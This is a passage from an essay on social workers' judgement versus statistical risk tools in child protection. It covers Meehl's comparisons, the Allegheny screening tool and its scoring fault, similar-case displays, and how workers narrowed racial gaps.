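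Social workers also don't necessarily learn well from experience. Munro, drawing on the psychologist Gary Klein's research, lists accurate and reasonably prompt feedback among the things experts need in order to learn. A worker who closes a case may never hear how the child got on. The model is at least trained on an outcome for each case, though that outcome, the child's removal from home, is an imperfect guide to harm.

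Schoen answers Moore that skilled people do more than match a new case to old ones. They also notice when it doesn't fit, and adjust. Schoen illustrates this with an experiment in which Inhelder and Karmiloff-Smith asked children to balance blocks on a metal bar, some of the blocks weighted at one end. Children of six or seven tried every block at its middle. When a weighted block fell, some kept trying the same spot and then said the block couldn't be balanced. Children of seven or eight began, often reluctantly, to revise their theory of how blocks balance and move the weighted ones off centre.

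A formula does not adjust in this way. It scores Sam as it would anyone else, with no warning that his case is unusual. Developers can add a useful warning for unusual combinations of recorded facts, but it could not take account of a neighbour or a bolt that nobody had coded.

### What the worker and the family do next

Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, wrote about teachers, police officers, social workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over them. Their work is difficult partly because the people they make decisions about "actually change as a result". A child whom officials treat as a delinquent may come to see himself as one, and spends his time among others with the same label, which makes delinquency more likely. The UK government's review quotes another writer who makes a similar point, that the situation "talks back".

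Ruth's decision not to question Carl in front of Sam will help shape what happens to Sam. If Dee had felt accused, she might have kept him at home on Thursday.

Part of this argument applies to everyone. If the outcome is still open, Ruth cannot know it either, and both she and the model should be modest. The more telling part is that she needs the answer to a different question. A risk score estimates the chance of removal given the recorded facts, under the practices that were in force when the data were collected:

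P(removal | facts)

Ruth wants to know what difference her action would make:

P(harm | facts, she acts) − P(harm | facts, she does not)

Suppose two families have the same risk score because each has a 30 percent chance of losing a child. Intensive help would cut that chance to 10 percent for one family but would not change it for the other.

Models can estimate such differences if there are records of comparable families whom agencies treated differently, ideally at random. In practice, getting these records is a large barrier. The Allegheny formula, for example, contains nothing about families whom nobody investigated. And no dataset will include enough visits in which a worker asked about a boy's drawings instead of a bolt to estimate what difference that made.

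Ruth is also part of the help, and more data would not change that. The UK government's review cites considerable evidence that relationship skills matter in helping people to change, whatever method the worker uses. Dee agreed to Thursday because of how Ruth had behaved in her kitchen. This is a strong reason not to replace Ruth with a model, but hardly a reason to keep a model's information from her.

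### Asking, looking again and being corrected

The critics' best reply to the argument from past cases is that a social worker can check her intuition, which holds even if intuition is often inaccurate. Ruth can go back and ask who fitted the bolt and when, talk to Sam without Carl in the building, and ring the hospital. Dee can tell her that she has misunderstood. These checks may turn up a fact missing from the file, and they may give a vague unease some support or dispel it. The Allegheny score, by contrast, comes from records that the family has no chance to explain during the call.

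Software can now ask follow-up questions too, but someone still has to be in the flat to see the kitchen, and the family has to be willing to answer.

Workers may not always use this advantage. Parents frequently told Munro's review for the UK government that workers had already made up their minds and would not listen to another explanation. Lipsky defended discretion because the work is too complicated for fixed formats and calls for "sensitive observation and judgment". But he also described how workers who set out to respond to individuals end up dealing with them in bulk when caseloads are heavy, and at worst fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, by Evans and Harris, describes the dispute over how much discretion social workers still have.

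The argument from context is much stronger for Ruth than for an Allegheny call screener. The screener can call back the person who made a report, but has little time and has never met the family. Ruth spent an afternoon with the family in her case and had another visit booked. If her agency cut her visits to ten minutes, the argument would be weaker, even if the agency bought no software.

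## The argument that statistical prediction beats unaided judgement

People who favour statistical prediction can accept that a worker like Ruth knows things that no file contains, but they doubt that this knowledge makes her forecasts better. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared how accurately professionals and formulas predict the same outcomes. The formulas have usually done at least as well, sometimes with much less information.

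### Meehl's comparisons

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the argument famous in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Recht (2025) restates its central question in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*: given a fixed set of data and a short list of possible outcomes, which predicts more accurately, a specialist weighing the data informally or a formula derived from past cases? Meehl had in mind questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend after release. He thought specialists were indispensable for open-ended questions.

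Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one counted. In all but one, the statistical predictions were roughly as accurate as the specialists' or more accurate. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's summaries of several. In one, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota by putting each student's high school rank and aptitude test score into an equation. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, had the same two numbers plus an interview, several more tests and an eight-page form filled in by the student. The clerk's predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women, against 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors' predictions. (A correlation of 0 means that the predictions are worthless, and 1 that they are perfect.) The differences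 were too small to prove the clerk better, but the counsellors' extra information did not make their predictions more accurate than the clerk's.

In another study, of social casework, skilled readers used material from clients' first interviews to predict which clients would improve. Their predictions were no better than chance, and the readers did not agree with one another. But they had also rated more specific features of each case, and a crude formula that combined those ratings did predict improvement, with a correlation of 0.62 in the cases used to build it and 0.52 in 47 new ones. The readers could evidently see what mattered in a case but could not combine it into a sound prediction. If Ruth rated how afraid Sam seemed to be of Carl, she would be doing the part of the job that the readers did well.

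Other evidence was more mixed. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared the predictions of two prison psychiatrists with a simple count of 21 factors, such as the type of offence, in 1,000 Illinois parole cases. According to Meehl, when the psychiatrists predicted success they were right in 85 and 80 percent of cases, against 76 percent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right in only 30 and 51 percent, against 69 percent for the count. The psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful, so they did not have to make a prediction in some of the hard cases. Recht, apparently using a different cut-off, gives the count 86 percent for success and 51 percent for failure.

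Meehl himself listed the weaknesses of the studies. Nearly all of them predicted success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from a serious mental illness. Often nobody knew how good the specialists were. Some researchers had tested a formula on the same people whose data they had used to set its weights, which overstates its accuracy, although others had put their formulas at a disadvantage by using rough, hand-picked weights.

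Later reviews were much broader and reached similar results. Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 comparisons, most of them from medicine and psychology. Recht reports that the formula was substantially more accurate in 46 percent, the two were about equal in 48 percent, and the professional was substantially more accurate in under 6 percent. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) collected 48 predictions, and the formula did better in 52 percent and the professional in 10 percent. In a large share of comparisons, the formula had little or no advantage in accuracy, though it was usually cheaper.

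Meehl also made a moral argument. In a 1986 article, which Pollock summarises, he complained that many psychologists and social workers did not know the evidence. He argued that it was unethical to forecast something important about a person by a less accurate and more expensive method, and that feeling warmer about that method was "a shabby excuse indeed". This is a fair answer to professionals who simply dislike equations, but not to those who worry about how clients feel when a machine judges them.

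### Why formulas do so well

Dawes, Faust and Meehl offered several explanations for the advantage of statistical prediction in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a person's answer can change with tiredness, a recent case or the order in which the facts arrive. A formula also weights each fact by how well it predicted the outcome in the past. Professionals seldom learn how their cases turned out, so they have little chance to do the same.

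Recht adds a mathematical reason. Suppose 100 families have identical recorded facts, and 30 of them will later lose a child to care. A formula that predicts "no removal" for all 100 is right 70 times. A worker who sees only the recorded facts cannot tell the 30 from the 70. If she predicts removal for 20 of them, she can expect to be right about 6 of those and about 56 of the other 80, or 62 in all. In general, if a share *q* of families with the same facts go on to the outcome, the highest accuracy that anyone can reliably reach from those facts is

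max(*q*, 1 − *q*)

and a formula reaches it by always predicting whichever result is more common. Recht concludes that statistical rules win "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average accuracy.

The proof holds only if the future resembles the past, there are enough past cases to estimate *q*, and the worker has nothing to go on except the recorded facts. The second condition is hard to meet for unusual combinations of facts. The third matters most, because a worker can beat the formula if she knows something else that separates the 30 families from the 70. Those who argue from context claim that she does, and researchers can test whether that knowledge improves her predictions.

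### Instruments in child protection

Researchers in child protection have mostly compared one kind of form with another, because workers in the agencies they studied already used forms. In a consensus-based system, experts agree on a list of things to look for, and the worker rates the family on them and then judges the risk. A statistical instrument, which this literature calls "actuarial", uses items that were associated with later abuse or neglect in past cases, and a formula sets the risk level.

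*Relative Validity of Actuarial- and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems* (Baird and Wagner, 2000) compared two consensus-based systems with one statistical instrument, using around 900 cases for each, to see whether families in the higher risk groups later had more reports of maltreatment. The statistical instrument separated the groups more accurately. *Predicting child maltreatment* (Van der Put, Assink and Boekhout van Solinge, 2017) pooled 30 studies of 27 instruments. The average AUC was 68 percent, where 50 percent is chance, and statistical instruments did better than those that relied on clinical judgement.

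In one of the clearest single comparisons, *Predicting relapse of problematic child-rearing situations* (Van der Put, Assink and Stams, 2016) compared a widely used Dutch safety checklist, which leaves the final judgement to the worker, with a new statistical instrument. The checklist had an AUC of 53 percent for predicting whether a family would come back into treatment, barely better than guessing. The statistical instrument reached 63 percent, which means that when it ranked a family that came back against one that did not, it still got the order wrong more than a third of the time. The researchers had developed the new instrument themselves, and two of them also worked on the 2017 review.

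The newest review, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* (Zhu, Pan and Zhao, 2025), ranks the types of instrument differently from the older reviews. It pooled 28 studies with 136,700 participants and found an overall AUC of 69 percent, almost the same as in 2017. Structured clinical judgement, in which the worker follows research-based guidelines and makes the final decision, ranked first at 75 percent. Statistical instruments averaged 66 percent and consensus-based ones 58 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

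This result is weaker than it looks, though social workers could reasonably welcome it. The review mostly compares instruments that different researchers tested on different families, so an instrument may have done well because its families were easier to tell apart. The review's classification of instruments is also doubtful. Zhu and colleagues put Minnesota's family risk assessment under structured judgement, and the study of it accounts for about 60 percent of the participants in the studies they list there. North Carolina adopted the same assessment and regards it as actuarial, according to NCDHHS's *NC Risk Assessment Validation*, a report for the state's health department. The structured judgement category also includes very poor tools, such as the Dutch checklist that did little better than guessing.

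These studies offer little evidence for either side about software like Allegheny's. Of the 27 tools in the 2025 review, professionals filled in 19 and families filled in seven. A computer system scored only one, which had an AUC of 76 percent in a single study. When a worker completes a statistical checklist, the formula uses what the worker saw in the home. The child protection studies therefore support the lesson of the casework study, that workers should make the observations and a formula should combine them. They provide little evidence on whether a formula without access to those observations would do better than the worker.

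### Two workers, one family

A family's outcome can depend on which social worker is on duty, which is one reason to distrust unaided judgement. Baird, Wagner and colleagues (2001), in *Risk Assessment in Child Protective Services*, found that decisions about children's safety varied significantly from worker to worker, and described some of the resulting actions as "completely indefensible". They blamed working conditions as well as the workers, who made very hard decisions with little training or guidance.

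A guided checklist does not necessarily make workers agree more. Dutch researchers measured agreement among workers who used the same safety checklist that did so badly at prediction, and among workers who did not use it. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.48 with the checklist and from 0.25 to 0.46 without it. The workers also disagreed about which warning signs were present.

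Disagreement between workers limits their average accuracy, even if nobody learns the right answers. Suppose two workers read the same 100 referrals, decide whether each family needs a visit, and disagree about 30 of them. One worker must be wrong in each of those 30 cases, so together they make at least 30 mistakes, an average of at least 15 each.

A formula that draws its data from existing records gives the same result whoever is on shift. A statistical checklist is less consistent, because two workers may answer its questions differently, and Baird and colleagues found variation between raters under every system they examined. But when a consistent formula is wrong, it makes the same mistake about every family with the same recorded facts, whereas a disagreement between two workers gives a supervisor a reason to look again.

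### The broken leg

Meehl gave an example of when a person should overrule the formula. According to records, a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, so a formula would predict a visit this Friday. But the professor has just broken a leg, and anyone who knows that should put the chance near zero. Tables of cinema visits don't include broken legs because they are too rare.

Nesta's *Human vs Machine*, by Thea Snow, describes a similar case for Molly, the imaginary English social worker. A child has missed a week of school and the tool rates the risk as low. Molly rings the mother, who is so erratic that Molly can recall only a few such calls in 20 years. Molly suspects an acute psychosis and escalates the case. In another example, a neighbour reports shouting, slammed doors and crying children, and the tool again rates the risk as low. Molly sends someone to assess the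 family because a colleague told her that morning about a child who died after a similar report. Snow regards the first decision as expert intuition and the second as bias.

Molly might well find the two decisions hard to tell apart, since in both she has alarming information that the tool lacks. They differ in how strongly that information bears on the family. A colleague's story about another child is almost no evidence about this one. The mother's behaviour on the phone is some evidence, but a parent can sound erratic for reasons that pose no danger to a child, so it is weaker than a broken leg is as evidence that someone won't go to the cinema.

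Meehl accepted that specialists may notice things that formulas miss, but insisted that "we can check up on him actuarially". Anyone can count how often a specialist's exceptions turn out to be right, and the arithmetic is less forgiving than it may seem. Suppose a rule is right in 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a worker reverses it in 100. If the rule was wrong in 60 of those, the worker corrects 60 mistakes and makes 40 new ones, so the total rises to 720. If the rule was wrong in only 30, the worker corrects 30 and makes 70, and the total falls to 660. With *w* for the number of reversed cases in which the rule was wrong, the new total is

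700 + *w* − (100 − *w*) = 600 + 2*w*

and the worker improves on the rule only if *w* is more than 50.

A worker could fail this test and still have real insight. The rule is wrong in 30 percent of cases, so reversing 100 decisions at random would correct about 30 mistakes. A worker who corrects 45 is clearly better than random at finding the rule's mistakes, but also reverses 55 correct decisions, so the number of correct decisions drops from 700 to 690. Improving on a more accurate rule takes more skill. If the rule is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, 100 random reversals would correct only about 10 mistakes, but the worker still needs to correct more than 50 to raise the total.

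The evidence needed to override the formula also depends on the probability it gives. If it puts the chance of an event at 45 percent, modest extra evidence justifies predicting the event. If it puts the chance at 10 percent, the new fact has to be more than nine times as common among families who later experience the event as among those who don't to justify the same prediction. A broken leg passes that kind of test easily. A worker who feels that a family "doesn't seem right" probably doesn't know whether that feeling would pass.

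Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that professionals who are free to make exceptions make too many. One study in Meehl's book offers some support for this. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students after interviewing each student for at least 45 minutes. When they saw the statistical prediction before making their own, theirs tended to be less accurate, though the result was of borderline significance. But counsellors who were poor predictors became as accurate as the good ones once they could use the statistical table.

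All this arithmetic treats every mistake as equally serious, which few social workers would accept. Suppose Molly thinks that missing a child in danger is ten times worse than making an unnecessary visit. Then a visit is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent, so she can sensibly reverse low ratings even if she is wrong four times out of five. A defender of formulas can fairly reply that the agency can build the same values into the tool by setting its cut-off at 9 percent. Molly's exceptions then have to improve on a rule that already reflects her priorities. But an agency that has never discussed how much worse one mistake is than the other cannot set the cut-off properly, and its workers may be overriding the tool for that reason alone.

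### What the comparisons leave out

Critics often object that the professionals in these studies saw only coded data and so could not use what they are good at. Meehl did want both sides to have the same information, to isolate how they combined it. But the Minnesota counsellors had met the students and knew far more about them than the clerk did, and this gave them no advantage. The objection is stronger against the casework study, whose readers worked from interview material and never met the clients. It is also a reason not to apply Meehl's results directly to Ruth, because a counsellor's interview is a conversation about a student's prospects, and high school grades are an unusually good guide to college grades. The fairest test of the argument from context would compare a formula that had only the records with someone who had spent an afternoon in the family's kitchen, and none of these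 studies did that.

Another difficulty is that officials helped to produce the outcomes in the child protection studies. Baird and Wagner counted later reports of maltreatment, the Dutch researchers counted returns to treatment, and the Allegheny tool predicts removal. If workers watch families more closely after rating them high-risk, they will find more to report, and the ratings will look more accurate than they were. But a worker may also foresee harm correctly and arrange help that prevents it, in which case the record will show a false alarm.

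These distortions can also favour human judgement. In an early study of psychiatric patients, the hospital staff's opinions probably influenced the ratings of who had recovered, which should have helped the staff's predictions, but the formula still beat them by a wide margin. Defenders of formulas can also point out that workers learn from the same distorted outcomes, when they hear about outcomes at all. But a formula that predicts what an agency will record better than a worker does is not necessarily better at finding children who are being hurt.

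The last difficulty is that a good forecast is not enough to decide what to do. Meehl and his critics disagree less here than they usually seem to, since Meehl limited his argument to questions with a few possible answers. It covers whether to send an investigator, but not how to help Dee through her mother's death while finding out whether her son is afraid of her partner.

Meehl's supporters would still say that any plan involves predictions. A worker who sends a father on a parenting course expects it to help, and the agency could check whether such expectations usually come true. This is a good argument for tracking what happens to families, but a weak one for using a risk score, which doesn't predict whether the course will help.

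## The argument for using past cases as information while people decide

The studies in Meehl's tradition are about whether a person or a formula should make a prediction. An agency can avoid that choice by leaving the decision with the worker and using software only to show her things she doesn't know. People who take this middle position can accept nearly everything the critics say about context. No database holds what Ruth saw in Dee's kitchen, but a police database might show that Carl's last partner called for help three times. Ruth would want to know that, even if the database lacked much else about the family. If no model can capture a whole case, that is a good reason not to let a model decide one, but an incomplete system can still be useful to the person who decides.

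The position depends on how workers use the information. Someone who weighed evidence perfectly would never decide worse, on average, after learning an extra fact, because she could ignore it if it was irrelevant. But real workers can give a fact too much weight or let it distract them from a more important one. The field experiment *Better Together?* (2025) showed that scores shift workers' attention, so even correct information could do harm.

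### Three kinds of information

A system can show a worker the family's own history, patterns across many families, or individual past cases that look like the present one.

Showing workers a family's history doesn't assume that families resemble one another, so the claim that every case is unique is no objection to it. But a summary can leave out what mattered. Kawakami and colleagues showed Allegheny workers a sketch of a screen listing facts they might have overlooked, such as "This is the mother's fourth referral." One call screener wanted to know what was in the reports. All four might be about the same incident, or neighbours might be reporting each other in retaliation, and the score would keep rising regardless. In such cases, the count would mislead a screener unless the screen also linked to the reports.

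Histories can also be out of date or incomplete. A supervisor complained that the tool counted a father's jail term from ten years ago but not the life he had led since. A screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems whose treatment had been in another county, so the records were missing and the score was low. Staff had to screen that referral in anyway. Eight workers discussed removing facts from the calculation, such as those about a dead relative, and all of them wanted to be able to do this and see how the score changed. Some suggested showing the supervisor both scores, and one supervisor wanted a written reason for each change.

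Language models could make long files easier to use because they can read the narrative as well as the codes. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), researchers working with a large Canadian child welfare agency tested whether such models could follow a family's progress through its case notes. The models helped to trace themes over time, but they could not correctly identify the notes relevant to the goals in the family's service plan, especially in complex cases. The researchers thought this was because the task takes discretion grounded in social work practice. Newer models may well do better, but a worker who reads only a model's summary still cannot tell what it left out.

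A worker can learn from patterns across families how often something happened in many earlier cases. A risk score like Allegheny's reduces this kind of pattern to one number.

A similar-case display is more concrete. It shows a few families whose records resemble the current family's and what happened to them.

### Two early statements

Wassall and colleagues cite two earlier works for the idea that software could support workers in this way. Neither tested it.

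*Decision-Making in Children's Social Care* (Tupper, Broad and colleagues, 2017), a report by the Behavioural Insights Team, analysed 123,131 episodes of care for about 49,000 children referred to three English local authorities between July 2010 and June 2014. The report first appeared in July 2016. The government's page for it, *Decision-making in children's social care* (2016), lists one later correction, to the results for children who speak English as an additional language.

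The team looked for factors associated with an authority's decision to take a referral further, or with the child later becoming a serious case. Many of the patterns differed between authorities, sometimes in direction. For example, when caseloads were higher, two authorities took a smaller share of referrals further and the third took a larger share.

In the only authority with the data, referrals were 8 percentage points less likely to go further if the parents had a recorded history of domestic violence, alcoholism or drug use, yet those children were more likely to become serious cases. The researchers wondered whether workers had come to see trouble in these families as normal, or whether other agencies were already helping them. The correlation can't show whether either explanation is right, but a worker about to close such a referral would benefit from knowing about it.

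The team had hoped to find factors that together strongly predicted which children needed further help, which would have supported the case for a predictive tool. They concluded that this "may not be possible" with the data they had, because many factors seemed to matter and important information was in free text. They suggested instead that feedback on the likely outcomes of different types of case could help workers exercise their judgement. They did not build or test this feedback, but supported the idea with earlier research in which statistical models had sometimes predicted abuse and neglect better than clinical judgement alone.

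Their own attempt to use free text shows how easily a pattern can mislead. They tested hundreds of words in one authority's notes. Referrals were more likely to go further if the notes contained "groomed" but less likely if they contained "grooming", apparently because workers used "grooming" when someone had accused the child of grooming others or when they were writing about training materials. "Love" was linked to further action because workers tended to write that a mother loved her children and then add a "but". Some of the estimates can't be right as they stand. According to the report, a mention of "SDM", a structured checklist, was linked to a fall of 154 percentage points in the chance of further action, but no probability can fall by more than 100.

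The Behavioural Insights Team's *Using Data Science in Policy* (2017) describes a model that predicted which of one authority's closed cases would return within three months and lead to a child protection plan or to the child entering care. Using the text alone, the model flagged just under 6 percent of all cases, and these included 45.6 percent of the returning cases.

A flag is less informative when such returns are rare. If 20 of every 1,000 closed cases came back, the model would flag about 60 cases and catch 9 of the 20. The other 51 flagged families would not return, and 11 unflagged families would. A flag like that is a good reason to reread a file before closing it, but not to do anything more drastic. The team was building a tool to show these predictions to social workers, whom it called "often rightly sceptical".

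The other work, *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017), assesses the Allegheny tool. Wassall and colleagues cite it when they mention surfacing relevant information from other cases, but it discusses the tool's risk score and never discusses showing workers other cases. Dare and Gambrill collected no data of their own and worked from two papers by the tool's developers.

They mainly argue that staff will make screening decisions with or without the tool, so it should be judged against the alternatives. They assert that predictive models make fewer errors than checklists and "even very good child protection professionals", but give no figures. They also think a score can help staff resist confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. They stress that a high score leads to a home visit, where a professional can find out whether the family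 is at risk. They approve of the tool on certain conditions, including training, continued monitoring and enough money to provide help that works.

Their case for using families' data without consent comes closest to the middle position. They argue that if the county was already entitled to look up these records after a call, the tool is only a better way of doing something the law permits. They add that the strength of this argument depends on how much of the tool's information "a diligent call screener" could have found.

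That condition holds only in part. A diligent screener could find out that a father had spent four months in jail, but not how much four months in jail had raised the chance of removal across tens of thousands of earlier referrals. The formula adds that information. The argument therefore applies better to accessing this family's records than to using other families' outcomes to rank this one.

### How software finds a similar case

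The usual method is called nearest neighbours. The software treats each case as a list of coded facts and measures how far apart two lists are. If *x* stands for the facts of the present case and *y* for those of a past one, a common measure of distance is

√((*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²)

The software calculates this for every past case and displays the few with the smallest distances. Kawakami and colleagues' sketch showed the nearest three.

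Suppose Ruth's agency has such a display and codes only five facts. Sam's record and those of two invented families might look like this:

| Coded fact (1 = yes, 0 = no) | Sam | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child is aged 5 to 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| School reports absence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent's partner lives in the home | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier referral | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adult has a mental health record | 0 | 0 | 1 |
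| Distance from Sam | | 0 | 1.7 |

Family A is a perfect match. In that family, the partner was keeping a boy at home until his bruises faded, and a judge ordered his removal. In Family B, a twelve-year-old girl was missing school to visit her dying grandfather, and the worker closed the case after one visit. If Dee is telling the truth, Sam's situation is much more like Family B's, but nobody coded the reason for the absences.

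Family A could still be useful to Ruth. She was uneasy about Carl, and the match might prompt her to ask the school which days Sam had missed. If they were all Fridays, that would support Dee's account. But the match would mislead her badly if she took it as a forecast.

Similar cases make poor forecasts partly because the screen shows so few of them. Suppose 200 past families have exactly the same codes as Sam's and 12 of them, or 6 percent, lost a child to care. If the software shows Ruth three of the 200 at random, she will see at least one removal about one time in six. Whether or not she does, she won't learn that the rate is 6 percent. The display could also give the rate, but then the forecast would come from the rate, and the three cases would mainly add detail.

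Designers also have to decide how much each fact should count when matching cases. The version in Sibyl, a set of screens for explaining risk scores, weighted all factors equally "for design purposes". The underlying model had 461 factors, and some overlapped, such as a child's age in years and separate yes-or-no factors for each age group. Equal weights would presumably count a difference in age several times. Designers could instead weight the facts by how well they predict removal, but then the cases shown as similar would be little more than cases with similar risk. Kawakami and colleagues suggest letting workers help define which cases are alike.

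### What screeners made of these displays

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for about a year with 19 social workers and supervisors who screen referrals in Larimer County, Colorado. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, also led the work on the county's risk model. Screening teams there spend five to ten minutes on a case. Before the researchers designed anything, some screeners said they would like to see similar cases they had handled, while others thought this would be too much to take in.

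The researchers then drew up five screens. One showed the current family's history with child welfare services alongside the histories of similar families on a shared timeline. Screeners said their profession discourages basing a decision on past cases that seem similar, because it can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a team might investigate a family because a similar family had a child removed. If the investigation led to another removal, the records would contain one more similar case that ended in removal.

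Zytek and colleagues recorded screeners' fears about the screen, but they left it out of both the decision-making tool and their formal user study, so they have no evidence on whether those fears were justified. County officials thought the screen could still be useful afterwards, for investigating odd predictions.

Thirteen screeners later tried the remaining screens in 73 case analyses. They named the list of factors behind the score as helpful in 92 percent of the analyses, but named the screen showing the removal rate at each score, a pattern across families, in only about 20 percent. The case data were synthetic, so the screeners were under no real pressure, but their ordinary work leaves little time for a second screen.

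The Allegheny workers were more divided. Over two visits, Kawakami and colleagues showed them ten ideas for changing the tool, though nobody saw all ten. Of the nine who discussed a display of similar past cases, six thought it would be at least somewhat useful, two thought it would not, and one was unsure. One screener liked the idea of having facts to back up a recommendation. Another thought it could make decisions more consistent between workers, but said its value would depend on how detailed the old cases were.

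Even so, many of them objected to comparing families at all. "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case," one supervisor said. The Allegheny score also depends on comparing families, but workers see only a number. The sketch made the comparison visible, so some of this hostility was probably towards the score itself.

One call screener warned that colleagues might assume similar cases would end the same way, which would entrench bias. But the same screener wanted to see similar cases to check the tool's score. If the screen showed what the tool had predicted for similar families in the past and what then happened to them, a worker could judge how far to trust its score for the current family.

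This is probably the best use anyone in these studies proposed for similar cases, because it tests the tool without treating another family's story as a forecast. It would need more than three cases, though. If Allegheny's top score means a 55 percent chance of removal, as the test data suggested, three families with that score will all keep their children by luck about one time in eleven. For twelve families, the chance is less than one in ten thousand, so luck would be a very poor explanation. The check would also count removal as the bad outcome, as the tool does.

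A search for similar past cases can also show that there are hardly any. Kawakami and colleagues sketched a warning that would flag cases with few close matches in the records and list the facts that made them unusual, such as a referral that names no perpetrator. Workers liked this better than a curve showing the range of possible scores, which several said they would ignore. One supervisor thought the warning was unnecessary because anyone reading the referral could see the case was unusual.

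### Learning from one's own past cases

Past cases could also give workers the feedback they seldom get on their own decisions, away from the pressure of a live referral. Four of the six Allegheny workers who discussed such feedback expected it to be at least somewhat helpful. One screener wanted to see how often supervisors had followed their recommendations, and imagined colleagues competing to do best. A supervisor said staff got mostly negative feedback, so a fuller record might raise morale.

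Defining a good decision is harder. Removing a child may be the harshest thing an agency does, but it may also be the right result if the child is in severe danger. One supervisor suggested counting only what happens within 90 days, because later events, such as the death of a single mother, may be unrelated to the screening decision.

The two workers who did not want feedback gave different reasons. A supervisor said there was already too much going on: "Once it's out of here, it's out of my hands." A screener looked up how some cases ended out of curiosity, but said this never changed later decisions because so much else affects what happens to a family. Both also feared that managers would use the results against them, although the researchers had asked them to imagine nobody else would see the figures.

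## Do workers know what the model misses?

When workers overrule a score, they usually say that it left something out. They may be right, and what they know may help them decide better. But people also find reasons for decisions they have already made, and those reasons can sound just as good. One way to tell the difference is to see what workers do when a score is wrong. Researchers were able to do this in Allegheny County because a software fault had produced wrong scores.

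### The wrong scores in Allegheny

For more than a year after the Allegheny tool went live in August 2016, it sometimes showed staff the wrong score. Some of its database queries returned zero when the records held another value, so the formula could treat a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. Most scores were still correct or nearly so. After the county disclosed the fault, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with those the tool should have shown, for 11,802 referrals that staff were free to screen in or out.

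Staff had been taking the tool into account. They screened in about 45 percent of referrals both before and after it arrived, but the mix of referrals changed. Among those whose correct score was high enough for a "mandatory" screen-in, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Staff didn't simply follow the tool either. If they had, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of a visit. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of the families whose correct score was higher, but only around 30 percent of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They screened in 66 percent of all the referrals that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. At lower scores, they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

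Caseworkers don't see the score, and their later decisions suggest that the screeners were right about many of the underrated families. Among the families with a displayed score of 11 to 15 whom staff screened in, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 percent of the rest.

This is good evidence that people can catch a model's mistakes, but these mistakes were unusual because screeners could look up the correct values in the county's database. A screener who saw several earlier referrals and disregarded a reassuring score was using information the model should have had. De-Arteaga and colleagues also used the model's own corrected score to identify the errors, so the comparison can't show whether screeners know things that a properly working model would miss. Something in the call may have alarmed them, but we can't tell from the data whether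 they were responding to what they heard or what they looked up.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that many of these screeners had learned to decide without a score, and that newer staff might not do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compared hotline screeners with different amounts of experience. The less experienced screeners followed the score more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. Senior workers were also far more likely to screen referrals in, even at similar scores, so the comparison does not show which group decided better. But if newer staff rely on the score more, they may be slower to notice the next fault.

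### A narrower racial gap

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions Allegheny staff made with a hypothetical rule that screened in every child with a score of 15 or more and screened out the rest. Soon afterwards the county sent the researchers better data, and they reran the analysis. The figures below come from the rerun, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), and cover referrals that staff were free to decide.

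| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The score alone (imagined) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

In July 2021 the researchers showed similar figures to nine call screeners and four supervisors at the county's hotline, and few were surprised. Nine of the thirteen thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services or the courts, and too low if they had little. Black families tend to have more such contact, so a worker who discounts it will narrow the racial gap without thinking about race. One supervisor called the change "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners did consider race, because they thought people report Black families too readily and white families not readily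 enough. One described a white fifteen-year-old boy who needed nine root canals. His dentist had tried for five years to get him to come in and had never reported the family.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an author's account on the blog of the research lab GroupLens, describes how one worker read old records. A relative had reported a filthy house, cocaine and a one-year-old left alone. The worker searched the parents' criminal and medical files only for signs of drug abuse, and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as no longer relevant. Critics of scores have this kind of reading in mind. But the worker and the score both favoured an investigation, so the case doesn't show that careful reading led to a different decision from the score's.

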